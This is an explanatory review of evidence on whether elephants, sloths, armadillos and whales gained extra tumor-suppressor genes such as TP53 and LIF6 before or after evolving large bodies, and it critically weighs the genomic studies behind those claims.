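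Elephants did not descend from tenrecs and inherited none of these copies, so the two rows are not evidence for *before*. At most, they make *before* more plausible, because if tumor suppressors often duplicate in small animals, a lineage may already have spare copies when it begins to evolve larger bodies. They also suggest that copies may accumulate whether or not bodies get larger, in which case some of the copies in elephants may be unrelated to size too.

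A duplication shared by elephants and tenrecs would be much better evidence, since it would probably date from the quarter-kilogram ancestor of all Afrotherians. Vazquez and Lynch included the sloth and the armadillo partly to identify such duplications, but their table of results has no row for the Afrotherian stem.

The other side branches give mixed results. The hyrax lineage shrank, and only one of its 35 enriched pathways was a cancer pathway, when chance would give about five. That fits *alongside*, as does the aardvark, which grew about 3.5-fold and had 38 cancer pathways, when chance would give 15. The manatee barely grew and had 10, slightly more than the seven expected by chance.

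### How much depends on poor genomes?

Vazquez and Lynch counted 12.9 to 23.7% of genes as duplicated outside Pseudoungulata, but only 3.3 to 7.8% within it. Poor genome assemblies account for much of this gap. The two worst cases are the golden mole, with 1,591 new duplications, and the elephant shrew, with 2,103, compared with 100 in the African savanna elephant.

Vazquez and Lynch say in their methods that they left these two species out of the pathway analysis. Yet their results include both as enriched, with cancer shares of 27% and 22%. The University at Buffalo's press release about the study, *How elephants evolved to become big and cancer-resistant* (2021), uses the same two species, the golden mole and the elephant shrew, as its examples of small animals with extra tumor suppressors, although the evidence is weakest for them.

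Leaving out the golden mole would also undermine the 37% result for Afrosoricida, because the duplications placed on that stem are the ones the tenrec and the golden mole share. Shared duplications are normally more reliable, but with this many suspect duplicates, chance matches are likely. If the two animals' duplicates were scattered at random among the 13,880 genes that the search found, they would share about 80 by chance, and Vazquez and Lynch put 79 on the Afrosoricida stem. This calculation is rough, and many of the duplicates must be real, but the number of shared genes is not good evidence of shared ancestry.

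Random errors would not explain why 37% of the enriched pathways involved cancer. False duplicates spread evenly across the genome should produce a share close to the 15% in random sets. The errors would have to favor cancer genes, and nobody has shown that they do. Still, the 37% represents ten overlapping pathways, and a few genes could account for most of them.

Without the golden mole and the elephant shrew, the only small-bodied species left are the rock hyrax, which had fewer cancer pathways than expected by chance, and the tenrec, which had 22 where chance would give 15. The tenrec is also one of four species with more than 500 new duplications, and all four have exactly 100 enriched pathways. This suggests that the software reported only the top 100, so the share of cancer pathways among the rest is unknown. The claim that tumor suppressor duplication is pervasive in small Afrotherians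 therefore has much less support than the Tethytherian and Proboscidean results.

Poor-quality DNA from extinct elephants causes a different error. Cancer pathways made up 53%, 41% and 34% of the enriched pathways on the separate branches leading to the savanna, Asian and forest elephants. They made up 27% on the Columbian mammoth's branch and none on the branches leading to the mastodon, the woolly mammoth and the straight-tusked elephant. Size can't explain this, because the straight-tusked elephant weighed about 14,000 kg, nearly three times as much as a savanna elephant. Taken literally, the high figures for the living species would support the view that the duplications came after large bodies, since these species' ancestors were already huge.

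A reviewer of Vazquez and Lynch's paper asked whether elephants gain and lose tumor suppressors that quickly, or whether the pattern came from gaps in the ancient genomes. Vazquez and Lynch replied that gaps caused some of it, but argued that gaps should affect all genes alike and so shouldn't make cancer pathways look enriched. That is a reasonable defense of the percentages but not of the dates, because the gaps make duplications look more recent than they were. Some of the apparently recent ones therefore belong on the Proboscidean stem or even earlier.

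### Pathways that only the elephants' order gained

Although tumor suppressor duplications turned up across the tree, Vazquez and Lynch found 12 cancer pathways that were enriched only on the Proboscidean stem. (They name 13, so either the count or the list is off by one.) The pathways fall into five groups:

- Cell division: whether a resting cell starts to divide, whether it passes the checkpoint before it splits, and the control of a protein complex that moves it through the later stages.
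- DNA repair: mainly nucleotide excision repair, in which the cell cuts out a damaged stretch of one DNA strand and fills the gap.
- Telomeres: the maintenance of the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes, which usually shorten as cells divide.
- Apoptosis: the assembly of proteins that activates the enzymes that kill a damaged cell.
- mTOR signaling: a system that adjusts cell growth to the supply of nutrients and also affects aging.

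These 12 pathways overlap, so they represent fewer than 12 separate discoveries. Three of them are nucleotide excision repair and two of its steps, and the telomere and mTOR groups each contain two closely related pathways that may share the same duplicated genes.

Vazquez and Lynch connect the list to observations of elephant cells. The cells repair DNA quickly, which fits the extra repair genes. They also withstand oxidative stress (chemical damage from reactive forms of oxygen), which their extra copy of the gene *SOD1* may explain. The cell-division genes are harder to interpret. Populations of elephant cells double in 13 to 16 days, compared with 21 to 28 days for those of other Afrotherians, but we would expect elephant cells to divide more slowly if the extra copies simply slowed division.

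Gene duplications in an enriched pathway don't necessarily protect against cancer. Tumors also need to maintain their telomeres, and they often use mTOR signaling to grow, so extra gene copies in those pathways could raise or lower cancer risk, depending on which genes duplicated and what the copies do. The repair and apoptosis genes are more likely to be defenses.

If these genes do protect elephants, they support the view that tumor-suppressor duplications came *alongside* larger bodies. The 300 kg ancestor that elephants share with sea cows would have lacked some important protections, which its descendants would have gained at some point as they evolved toward four tons. "Ghost" duplications leave some doubt here too, since a copy that the manatee lost would look exclusive to the elephants' order.

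The timing is similarly doubtful for individual genes. Vazquez and Lynch list 16 as uniquely duplicated within the elephants' order, among them *STK11* and *BRD7*. But elsewhere in the paper they place the *STK11* duplication on the Paenungulate stem and the *BRD7* duplication on the Tethytherian stem, and they report well-preserved extra copies of both in the manatee. The earlier placement is more convincing for these two genes because it would explain the manatee's copies.

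Another reviewer asked whether the extra copies worked, so Vazquez and Lynch checked the sequences of the 16 genes in elephants and manatees. Most of the copies were well preserved, but in the manatee the extra copies of *MAPRE1*, *BUB3* and *COX20* contained premature stop signals, as did at least one copy each of five other genes, including *TP53*. Vazquez and Lynch kept such copies in the analysis because some elephant genes with the same defect still contribute to the response to DNA damage. The manatee's copies may have worked in the Tethytherian ancestor and decayed since, or they may never have worked. If they never worked, that ancestor was less able to resist cancer than the number of duplications on the Tethytherian stem suggests.

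### Three giant lineages, one observation

Giants evolved three separate times in Afrotheria, but one reviewer pointed out that the genomes in the study don't provide three independent tests of the link between body size and duplication. Among the species analyzed, only the elephants and their extinct relatives are very large, and the next largest, the manatee, shares the Tethytherian stem with them. A single increase in size and a single burst of duplication on that stem could account for most of the association.

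Vazquez and Lynch conceded that they had "a single macroevolutionary observation" of growth and reduced cancer risk, but argued that each of the hundreds of duplications provides a smaller observation. If every kind of gene were equally likely to duplicate and spread through a population, the duplicates should not favor cancer pathways. Finding the expected pathways on the expected branches would then support a connection with size. They added, however, that some kinds of genes may duplicate or spread more easily than others.

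That reply answers only part of the objection. Hundreds of genes can make it more certain that cancer genes multiplied on the Tethytherian stem, but they can't show that growth was the reason, because they all duplicated in the same lineage, which also changed in many other ways over the same period. Cancer pathways also stood out on branches without growth but not on the branch with the largest proportional growth, so they track growth less closely than the reply implies. Analyzing genomes from *Titanohyrax* and Steller's sea cow in the same way would provide two more tests.

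### "Preceded," "prior to or coincident with," or "not necessarily coincident"?

Vazquez and Lynch describe the order differently in different parts of their paper. In the introduction, they write that the duplications "preceded the evolution of species with exceptionally large body sizes." In the discussion, they say the duplications and the growth were "not necessarily coincident." Among their caveats, they say the duplications may have lowered cancer risk "either prior to or coincident with" growth. Vázquez Díaz had used "preceded" in a chapter title the year before. At the start of a later paper, Vazquez, Pena and colleagues (2022) summarized the Afrotherian results by writing that reduced cancer risk had evolved "coincident with" the duplications.

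"Preceded" is accurate for the Tethytherian duplications if exceptionally large means several tons, because elephants' ancestors had those copies when they weighed about 300 kg. The 157 duplications on the Proboscidean stem could have come at any stage of the growth to 4,114 kg, so the word doesn't describe them. "Preceded" also doesn't mean that the defenses evolved in small animals. The support for that claim on the elephants' own line comes from the Paenungulate stem, where the result is barely above chance and the ancestor already weighed 25 kg.

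For Afrotherians as a whole, the safest description is that tumor-suppressor duplications were "not necessarily coincident" with the evolution of large bodies. That wording allows for the tenrec and the Pseudoungulate stem, but it is compatible with duplications coming before, during or after the increase in size. For the elephants' line alone, "prior to or coincident with" fits better, because some duplications were in place before the animals reached elephant size and more arose on the branch where they reached it.

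That phrase rules out duplications coming after growth, but the study never tested whether defenses lagged behind it. The data can't show which came first when growth and duplication fell on the same branch. The Pseudoungulate stem is the only branch where growth seems to have come well before the duplications. Nine genes are too few to show whether those animals outgrew their defenses or relied on protections other than extra gene copies.

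## When did elephants gain their extra copies of TP53?

Sulak and colleagues also estimated when *TP53* duplicated, which shows the order in more detail than the branch-by-branch counts do. They date the first retrogene to about 64 million years ago (95% interval 62.3 to 66.2). No further copies became established for some 25 million years. The retrogenes then multiplied rapidly after about 40 million years ago (30.8 to 48.6).

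The rock hyrax and the manatee still have one retrogene each. The American mastodon had three to eight, and the woolly and Columbian mammoths had about 14. Among living elephants, the Asian elephant has 12 to 17 and the African savanna elephant has 19.

The first retrogene clearly appeared before elephants' ancestors reached elephant size, but it probably gave no protection. The copy with the best evidence of working appeared much later, possibly when they already weighed more than a ton.

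### How researchers can tell which copies are older

Sulak and colleagues found nearly the same arrangement of mobile DNA elements around all 19 retrogenes. Repeated copying of a single stretch of chromosome would produce this pattern, whereas retrogenes that had each formed separately from *TP53* RNA would sit in unrelated parts of the genome.

Copying of this kind leaves a record of the order in which the copies arose, because a new copy starts with all the old one's mutations and the two then gain further mutations separately. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, used small deletions to check this order. Retrogenes 2, 3, 4 and 5 all lack the same DNA base, and 3, 4 and 5 also lack a second base that retrogene 2 still has. Retrogene 2 must therefore have split from the other three before they split from one another.

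All 19 elephant retrogenes share two older deletions with those of the hyrax and the manatee. The first copy therefore almost certainly dates from the Paenungulate stem, before hyraxes split from the lineage of elephants and manatees, as Sulak and colleagues concluded. Vazquez and Lynch placed it after that split, in the Tethytherian stem, but their genome-wide screen may have failed to count the hyrax's copy.

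The small tenrec has a *TP53* retrogene that formed independently. Sulak and colleagues also found such retrogenes in marsupials, some bats, and the group that includes rodents and rabbits. *TP53* retrogenes evidently form in mammals of many sizes, so growth or cancer need not explain the first one in the elephants' line.

### Did copies and body size increase together?

Sulak and colleagues plotted TP53 copy number and the body sizes of fossil Proboscideans against time, and concluded that the two "closely mirrored each other." Gaughran and colleagues repeated the claim in their commentary, writing that copy number and body size "increased together." The table lists the copy numbers beside the available estimates of body mass.

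| Million years ago | *TP53* retrogenes | Estimated body mass |
|---|---|---|
| About 64 | First retrogene forms | 25 kg (Vazquez and Lynch) or about 3 kg (Nunney) |
| 64 to 40 | One | About 300 kg at the split from sea cows (Vazquez and Lynch) |
| About 40 | Rapid copying begins | No separate estimate |
| About 25 | 3–8, judging by the mastodon | About 4,100 kg, or 1,100 kg if the published figure is a misprint (Vazquez and Lynch) |
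| Today | 19 in the African savanna elephant | 4,800 kg |

Estimates of the mass of elephants' early ancestors differ widely. Nunney relies on fossil research indicating that the ancestor of about 60 million years ago was roughly the size of a rock hyrax. Vazquez and Lynch's reconstruction puts the ancestor that elephants share with sea cows at a hundred times that mass. If Nunney is right, nearly all the increase in size came after the first retrogene appeared.

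Almost any two quantities that rise over the same period will look correlated. Here both rose in a single lineage, so the curves provide only one independent observation, however many points they contain. The species counts add little because African elephants, Asian elephants and mammoths separated within about the last eight million years and inherited most of their copies from the same ancestor. Only the mastodon split off partway through the expansion, and its count comes from three short pieces of DNA. The upper figure of eight copies is not an independent check on the dates, because Sulak and colleagues reached it by assuming that the mastodon lacked any copy that their dated tree placed after the split.

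The date ranges are too wide to show whether the first few extra copies of TP53 appeared before elephants began to grow very large or at about the same time. Quanta Magazine's *A zombie gene protects elephants from cancer* (2017) puts the start of that growth at about 30 million years ago. Rapid copying started long before then if it began 48.6 million years ago, but at about the same time if it began 30.8 million years ago.

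Most of the copies arose even later. If the common ancestor of mastodons and elephants had three to eight retrogenes, then 11 to 16 of the African elephant's 19 arose within the last 25 million years. That ancestor already weighed at least a ton, so these copies came too late to help the lineage reach that size. If the higher estimate of its mass is right, it was nearly as heavy as a modern elephant, and the number of copies more than doubled afterward while body mass hardly changed. Copy number would then not have closely mirrored body mass. If the lower estimate is right, body mass rose more than fourfold over the same period, so copies and size could have continued to increase together.

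### When did the copies begin to work?

The evidence that some retrogenes work comes from three kinds of experiment by Sulak and colleagues. They exposed skin cells to DNA-damaging drugs, and elephant cells generally began to self-destruct at lower doses than cells from hyraxes, aardvarks and armadillos. Silencing the retrogenes in elephant cells weakened the response to damage. Adding retrogene 12, the most active copy, to mouse cells made them modestly more likely to die after damage.

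A nearby mobile DNA element appears to switch on retrogene 12. Sulak and colleagues concluded that this switch is younger than the retrogenes, so the first retrogenes were probably silent. They also tested the element's original sequence, or the nearest approximation to it, and found that it did not increase gene activity. The African elephant's version increased activity about threefold and the Asian elephant's about 1.4-fold, so the element had to mutate before it could work as a switch.

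Nunney found the relevant part of the element beside some of the retrogenes in the group numbered 7 to 19, and beside no others. He uses Sulak and colleagues' tree to date that group to about 25 million years ago. Cells from both African and Asian elephants use retrogene 12, so it was probably in place before their lineages separated seven or eight million years ago. Retrogene 12's protection would then have begun between those dates, when elephants' ancestors already weighed a ton or more.

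This is the best evidence in elephants that the extra tumor suppressors came after large size. But retrogene 5, which lacks the element, also shows some activity, so weaker protection may have started earlier. The 25-million-year date is uncertain because it depends heavily on the molecular clock.

### Could the copies have accumulated by chance?

Nunney doubts that protection against cancer explains much about the number of copies. He argues that most of them spread by genetic drift, the random process by which a harmless mutation sometimes becomes universal in a population.

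He points first to how damaged the copies are. The full p53 protein, which *TP53* encodes, is 390 amino acids long in elephants. Deletions had shortened the part of the retrogene that matches it to 157 amino acids before the retrogene first duplicated in the elephants' line, so no duplication gave elephants a second complete p53. In 14 of the 19 copies, the matching part is now 88 amino acids or shorter.

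He also looked for signs of selection by comparing the rate of mutations that change the protein with the rate of those that don't. Selection usually removes most protein-changing mutations from a working gene, so the ratio of the first rate to the second falls well below 1, while in a dead gene it stays close to 1. The ratio was 1.20 across the first 88 positions of the elephant retrogenes, which is not statistically different from 1. It was 0.90 in the part beyond the stop signal, which can't produce protein.

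Finally, drift would produce the same rising curve that Sulak and colleagues attributed to growth. If every copy has the same small chance of duplicating, then two copies produce new ones twice as fast as one, and the total grows exponentially. Nunney estimates that chance at about 1.1 in a million per generation of 25 years, which makes the total grow by about 4.6% per million years. Starting from one copy 64 million years ago, we would expect roughly:

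- six copies 25 million years ago, when mastodons split off with three to eight
- 13 copies eight million years ago, when African and Asian elephants separated
- 19 copies today.

The final figure has to match, because Nunney fitted the rate to the same curve. The long pause after the first retrogene fits too. At this rate, a single copy would wait about 22 million years on average before duplicating, so a pause of 25 million years would be unremarkable. (Nunney reads the same tree as showing a second copy only about ten million years after elephants split from their relatives. Drift could easily produce that as well.)

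The forest elephant's TP53 retrogenes are also more consistent with drift than with selection for size. The forest elephant is smaller than the savanna elephant and descends from larger ancestors, yet Nunney cites an estimate of more than 20 retrogenes in its genome.

The hyrax and the manatee are harder to explain with this model. They inherited the same retrogene, which had about 60 million years to duplicate. At the elephants' rate, each would have only about a 6% chance of still having only one copy, and the chance that both would is below 1%. So either selection favored extra copies in elephants or the elephants' retrogene was unusually prone to duplicating. Nunney suggests that one of the first two copies may have moved to a part of the genome where duplication was easier, which would explain why retrogene 1 produced no further copies.

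Even heavily shortened copies can affect cells. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* reports that one such copy triggers cell death without switching on other genes the way normal p53 does. The paper leaves open whether the copies multiplied randomly or under selection. Nunney accepts that selection may have preserved one or a few copies. By his calculations, an elephant descended from a hyrax-like ancestor needs the equivalent of only one or two additional tumor suppressors, far fewer than 19. Whether the extra tumor suppressors came before or after large bodies therefore depends on when those few useful copies arose, and may not depend on the total number.

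### Did the genes that regulate TP53 duplicate first?

Sulak and colleagues suggest, based on experiments in mice, that having more than about two or three extra copies of *TP53* is harmful, although normal regulation of the gene can reduce the harm. A lineage might therefore need to regulate *TP53* better before it could benefit from extra copies.

In Vazquez and Lynch's reconstruction, *STK11* and *GTF2F1*, two genes involved in regulating *TP53*, duplicated on the Paenungulate stem. The first *TP53* copy followed on the Tethytherian stem, along with a copy of a third regulator, *BRD7*. They propose that the earlier duplications may have helped the *TP53* retrogenes become useful.

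If the first *TP53* retrogene arose on the Paenungulate stem, this order no longer holds. *STK11* and *GTF2F1* duplicated on that same branch, so they could have duplicated before or after *TP53*, and *BRD7* duplicated later. Vazquez and Lynch also give a different sequence in their discussion, where they place *BRD7* before *TP53* and move the *TP53* duplication to the Proboscidean stem.

The branches may even be too close together to put in order. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* (Bowman and Lynch, 2024) treats elephants, sea cows and hyraxes as splitting at a single point because most genes don't clearly support any particular order. The *TP53* retrogenes show the same problem. Nunney found a seven-base deletion that elephants share with the hyrax but not with the manatee, although most evolutionary trees place the manatee closer to the elephant.

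A weaker version of Vazquez and Lynch's idea could still be true. All three regulators duplicated before elephants and sea cows separated, and therefore before the *TP53* retrogenes multiplied around 40 million years ago. The date of that expansion matters more than the date of the first retrogene, which was probably silent. No one has tested whether the extra regulators made the expansion possible.

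### When did LIF6 come back to life?

*LIF6*, a copy of the gene *LIF*, stopped working and later regained a function. When DNA damage activates p53 in an elephant cell, p53 switches on *LIF6*, which helps kill the cell. According to Quanta Magazine, manatees and hyraxes also have extra copies of *LIF*, but only living and extinct elephants have *LIF6*.

The estimated date of the elephant LIF gene's revival has changed by about 28 million years. The 2017 preprint *A zombie LIF gene in elephants is up-regulated by TP53*, by Vazquez, Sulak and colleagues, put it at about 31 million years ago. When the paper appeared in a journal the following year, Science News' *A resurrected gene may protect elephants from cancer* dated it to roughly 59 million years ago.

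The preprint linked the later date for *LIF6*'s revival to the origin of large bodies, and Science News placed the earlier date around the time larger bodies began to develop. Elephants' ancestors grew larger over tens of millions of years, so almost any date in that period would fit these descriptions. We can't tell from them whether the gene was working before the animals became very large.

The published paper's date deserves more weight than the preprint's. If it is right, *LIF6* was active long before elephants reached several tons and before most of the *TP53* retrogenes existed. That would make *LIF6* a better example than *TP53* of a cancer defense that came before large size. The preprint's date of 31 million years ago would instead put *LIF6* close to when elephants began to grow immense, which would suggest that the defense and large size evolved together. *LIF6* could have helped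 at either date, because it responds to p53 and the elephants' ancestors already had the original *TP53* gene.

### Did other genes change as elephants grew?

Changes within existing genes, as well as duplications, can improve defenses against cancer. Bowman and Lynch compared 13,310 genes across 261 mammals and found evidence that selection had favored protein changes in 496 genes on the elephant lineage. They classed another 660 as probably evolving rapidly. These included genes that repair DNA, control cell division and kill damaged cells.

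Each of the 496 genes passed because its result had a probability of 5% or less, assuming no such selection. With 13,310 genes and an exact test, about 665 would pass by chance. Bowman and Lynch describe their tests as conservative, so the real number of false positives should be smaller, but the total alone isn't evidence of unusual selection. The 660 rapidly evolving genes are weaker candidates because they passed only a looser threshold of 20%.

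Different scans have also produced very different lists of genes. Bowman and Lynch tested 492 of the genes that an earlier scan of 12 species had identified in elephants, and only 32 passed again. They suggest the results may differ because the scans used different numbers of species and aligned the sequences differently.

The preprint can't establish an order because it combines all the changes on a stem lineage of about 53 million years with the more recent ones in African elephants. Bowman and Lynch also didn't run the same tests on the branches leading to small Afrotherians, so they can't show that cancer genes changed more in elephants than in animals that stayed small. But if even some of these changes reduced cancer, elephants had defenses of unknown age, so we can't date their resistance to cancer from the age of the *TP53* copies.

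### Did the copies evolve to protect sperm?

Another possible reason for the extra copies is sperm production. In most mammals, the testes hang outside the body, where they stay cooler. Vollrath (2023), in *Uncoupling elephant TP53 and cancer*, notes that mammals generally seem to need testes 2 to 4°C cooler than the body to produce healthy sperm. Mouse testes are usually at 34°C, and heating them to 38°C damages the DNA of developing sperm so badly that the cells die.

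An elephant's testes stay deep inside its body, and a large animal generates a lot of heat when it moves. Vollrath cites measurements from a sensor in the ear artery of a four-ton bull. The bull's blood was about 36°C at rest, around 40°C during activity, and briefly 44°C when it ran up a slope. He proposes that elephants' testes were exposed to more heat as the animals evolved larger bodies, and that extra *TP53* copies spread because they protected the DNA of developing sperm. Any protection against cancer would have been a side benefit at first. He also argues that selection on sperm is much stronger than selection against cancer, because cancer often kills animals after they have finished reproducing.

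On this hypothesis, growth created a problem other than cancer, and the extra copies arose after the growth or alongside it. A match between copy number and body size would then not be evidence of how much cancer protection a large body needs.

Vollrath points out that whales have no extra *TP53* copies and cool their internal testes with a network of blood vessels, which suggests that large animals can deal with the heat in other ways. Internal testes alone don't lead to extra copies. Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Loss of RXFP2 and INSL3 genes in Afrotheria*, concluded that undescended testes evolved independently in several Afrotherian lineages, but Sulak and colleagues found no more than one *TP53* retrogene in any Afrotherian outside the elephants' order. Vollrath could reply that those animals are too small to overheat in the same way.

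A more serious problem is that male mice with 15 extra copies of *TP53* were nearly infertile in an experiment described by Sulak and colleagues, because most of their developing sperm cells self-destructed. More p53 could remove damaged sperm cells, but it can also remove too many. The elephant's shortened copies may avoid this harm, although nobody has shown that they help.

Other genes might protect elephant sperm instead. *Comparative genomics reveals molecular mechanisms underlying health and reproduction in cryptorchid mammals*, a survey of 30 genomes, found signs that DNA repair and cancer resistance help mammals without a scrotum stay healthy. That partly supports Vollrath, but it doesn't single out *TP53*. *Heat Shock Related Protein Expression in Abdominal Testes of Asian Elephant* examined proteins that protect other proteins from heat damage, and reports that it is still unclear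 how elephants produce normal sperm at abdominal temperatures.

Nunney's argument also applies to Vollrath's hypothesis. If the retrogenes show no sign of selection, there is no evidence that they were selected either to protect sperm or to prevent cancer. Vollrath presents the hypothesis as one to test, first by measuring the temperature of elephants' testes and then by comparing p53 in other mammals whose testes stay inside the body.

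## Do sloths, armadillos, whales and other animals show the same order?

Only one lineage of giants in the elephants' family has genomes to study, so we can't tell from that family whether tumor suppressors usually multiply before animals grow large. Giants also evolved among the sloths, armadillos, whales and tortoises. Sloths and armadillos are the clearest case so far of tumor suppressors multiplying first, although the researchers' method detected early duplications better than late ones. Nobody has dated the duplications in whales. Across living mammals and fish, large species don't clearly have more copies of tumor suppressors than small ones.

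### Early duplications in sloths, anteaters and armadillos

Sloths, anteaters and armadillos make up the mammal group Xenarthra. The living species are fairly small. Sloths generally weigh 3.5 to 5.5 kg, and the heaviest armadillos about 33 kg. Some of their extinct relatives were much larger. The ground sloth *Megatherium* weighed nearly 4,000 kg, and *Glyptodon*, a giant armadillo, about 800 kg.

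Vazquez, Pena and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel evolution of reduced cancer risk and tumor suppressor duplications in Xenarthra*, searched the genomes of three sloths, two anteaters and three armadillos, using much the same method as Vazquez and Lynch had used for elephants. They placed nearly all the duplications on three stem lineages:

| Stem lineage | Genes duplicated | Cancer pathways among enriched pathways |
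|---|---|---|
| All Xenarthra | 149 | 26 of 92 (28%) |
| Sloths and anteaters | 147 | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Armadillos | 139 | 0 of 1 |

The first row favors duplication *before* large size. Giant ground sloths and glyptodonts both descend from the animals on that branch, but they became giants later and separately. The early duplications can't have been a response to giant size, which no Xenarthran had yet reached, and both kinds of giant could have inherited them. Vazquez and colleagues conclude that the burst of duplications came "prior to" large bodies and may have allowed them to evolve. They say the same about the ancestor of elephants, sea cows and hyraxes, where the evidence was barely above chance. The Xenarthran result is stronger, since 28% is nearly twice the share that random sets of genes gave in the elephant study. But the researchers report no random sets for Xenarthra, and their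 statistical threshold allows about one in four of the enriched pathways to be a false positive.

Vazquez and colleagues report a marked fall in intrinsic cancer risk on the Xenarthran stem. This figure again comes from estimated body mass, so the animals in their reconstruction must have grown considerably on that branch. The first burst of duplications therefore came alongside some growth and before the much greater growth that produced the giants, so "prior to" is also only partly right here.

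The ancestors of living sloths may not always have been small. The two-toed sloth weighs about 5.5 kg, but members of its branch of the sloth family tree averaged 236 kg. Like birds, two-toed sloths may have kept cancer defenses that suited larger ancestors.

A bigger problem is that the method could easily miss late duplications. Only two of the eight genomes, those of the nine-banded armadillo and Hoffmann's two-toed sloth, were high-quality, so Vazquez and colleagues started with genes that had clearly duplicated in one of those two species, then looked for the same duplicates in the other six. They would have missed a gene that had duplicated only in the giant anteater, for example. They found very few duplications on later branches, but with this method they would have found few even if there were many. They also had no nuclear genomes from *Megatherium* or *Glyptodon*, so they could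 not detect any copies that these giants gained while or after they evolved large bodies.

Experiments on living cells give some independent support for an early defense. Vazquez and colleagues treated skin cells with mitomycin C, a drug that damages DNA. Sloth, anteater and armadillo cells all self-destructed at lower doses than cells from hyraxes, aardvarks, humans, bats, chickens and turtles, though elephant cells were even more sensitive. Sloths, anteaters and armadillos are the three branches of one group, so their common ancestor probably had this sensitivity too. But the researchers tested only one cell type from one individual of each species, and they haven't shown that the duplicated genes cause the sensitivity.

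Sloth cells also multiply slowly, taking about 65 hours longer to double in number than cells from other mammals. This might give the cells more time to repair their DNA, and the cancer pathways in the table's second row do involve cell division. But anteaters inherited the same duplications, and their cells multiply at an ordinary speed. Sloth cells must have slowed down for some additional reason, perhaps after the two groups separated.

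### Armadillos have little cancer but no burst of their own

Vazquez and colleagues also collected necropsy records to find out how often these animals get tumors:

| Group | Necropsies | Animals with tumors | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloths | 109 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Anteaters | 202 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Armadillos | 333 | 2 | 0.6% |
| All Xenarthra | 644 | 9 | 1.4% |

The average for other placental mammals in their data was 17.6%. (The percentages above come directly from the counts, because some of the printed ones are wrong. For the southern tamandua, a small anteater, the paper gives 0.07, or 7%, for one tumor in 60 animals. The correct figure is 1.7%, which also fits the confidence interval printed beside it.)

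Armadillos complicate the argument that tumor suppressors multiplied before animals grew large. Sloths and anteaters had two bursts of tumor-suppressor duplication in their ancestry, while armadillos had only the first. If the duplications explain the low cancer rates, we might expect armadillos to have more cancer than sloths and anteaters, but they appear to have less. Vazquez and colleagues conclude that tumor suppressors also multiplied on the armadillo stem, but their results show no such burst there. The only enriched pathway on that branch makes cholesterol.

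Perhaps the first burst of duplications gave enough protection, and the second made little difference to cancer. Tumor suppressors would still have multiplied before the animals grew large, and glyptodonts would have reached 800 kg largely with defenses inherited from the first Xenarthrans. Or armadillos may rely on something other than extra gene copies, in which case the duplications may not explain the low cancer rates in sloths and anteaters either.

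The armadillos' advantage may also not be real. Of the 333 armadillos, 153 came from a leprosy research colony, where scientists infected many of them and later killed them to collect tissue. Animals killed for research may not live long enough to develop the tumors of old age. Without the colony, 2 of 180 armadillos had tumors, or 1.1%. Even with the colony included, the three groups had only nine tumors in total, too few for a firm comparison. If all three groups had the same true rate, armadillos would have two or fewer of the nine about 7% of the time.

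The low rate for Xenarthra as a whole is more secure, although most species had too few necropsies for reliable individual estimates. That rate covers only the small living animals. Nobody knows how much cancer the giants had, but they weren't immune. Vazquez and colleagues cite a report of a pituitary tumor in a fossil ground sloth.

### Did whales gain tumor suppressors before they became giants?

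Baleen whales, which filter small prey from seawater, became giants only recently in their history. *Independent evolution of baleen whale gigantism linked to Plio-Pleistocene ocean dynamics* (Slater, Goldbogen and Pyenson, 2017) compared the lengths of living species with lengths estimated from fossil skulls. For most of the group's history of more than 30 million years, even the largest species were under 10 m long. In the best-fitting model, body length drifted randomly until about 310,000 years ago, then tended to increase. The date is uncertain, with a range of 130,000 to 4.5 million years ago.

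Rule, Duncan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Giant baleen whales emerged from a cold southern cradle* that baleen whales grew more gradually, starting about 16 million years ago. They describe an Australian whale about 9 m long that lived between 16 and 21 million years ago, and argue that biologists missed the gradual growth because only 19% of the fossils come from the Southern Hemisphere.

The two accounts differ on the pace, but in neither was the common ancestor a giant. In Slater and colleagues' reconstruction, bowhead whales and the blue whale's relatives evolved lengths over 10 m independently. So if a tumor suppressor duplicated in the common ancestor of living baleen whales, it did so before any of them became giants.

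Tejada-Martinez, de Magalhães and Opazo (2021), in *Positive selection and gene duplications in tumour suppressor genes*, examined 1,077 human tumor suppressors in 15 mammals, including five toothed whales and two baleen whales, the minke and the bowhead. Whales and dolphins gained and lost copies of these genes at an estimated rate of 0.00074 per gene per million years, about 2.4 times the rate of 0.00031 in the other mammals.

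When Tejada-Martinez and colleagues estimated separate turnover rates for different parts of the whale tree, baleen whales accounted for the difference. Their rate was 0.0019, compared with 0.00022 for the earliest whales and 0.00015 for toothed whales. The researchers suggest that this fast turnover may have favored both gigantism and long life.

We can't tell from these rates whether the copies came before the giant bodies, because Tejada-Martinez and colleagues didn't date any individual duplication. They also describe the fast rate inconsistently. In the results, they assign it to the last common ancestor of baleen whales, which would put the changes before gigantism. In the methods, they say they estimated it across the whole baleen group, which includes the separate minke and bowhead lineages. Changes on the bowhead's own branch could have come before, during or after the evolution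 of its large body.

Fast turnover doesn't necessarily mean better protection either, since the rate includes losses as well as gains. Tejada-Martinez and colleagues measured only tumor suppressors, so we can't tell whether baleen whales' other genes turned over just as quickly.

They also list 71 tumor suppressors that duplicated in at least one whale or dolphin species. The bowhead, which can live for over 200 years, has the most duplicates. A simple way to test the order would be to check which of them the much smaller minke shares. The shared duplicates probably predate the giants, while those found only in the bowhead may be more recent.

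Changes within existing genes give better evidence on timing. Tejada-Martinez and colleagues found signs that selection had altered six tumor suppressors in the ancestor of baleen whales, so these changes came before gigantism. But they may not have been responses to cancer, because one of the six also affects hair, which whales have mostly lost, and two affect blood vessels, which had to adapt to life underwater. *A phylogenomic analysis of the role and timing of molecular adaptation* (2015) also reports selection on at least 12 DNA-repair or cancer-suppression genes in the baleen lineage.

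Some changes seem to have come later. *Return to the Sea, Get Huge, Beat Cancer* (2019) identifies 33 cancer-related genes under selection in the humpback's lineage and says such selection "accompanied" gigantism. *The genome of the pygmy right whale illuminates the evolution of rorquals* (2023) compares three pairs of baleen whales, each with one large and one small species, such as the blue whale and Rice's whale. Of 1,266 genes, 74 to 95 had changed unusually fast in each pair, and six had in all three. If the three sets were independent, we would expect less than one gene in all three. These repeated changes could mean that each giant lineage adapted the same genes as it grew. But some genes evolve quickly in every lineage, and comparing two species doesn't show which species changed.

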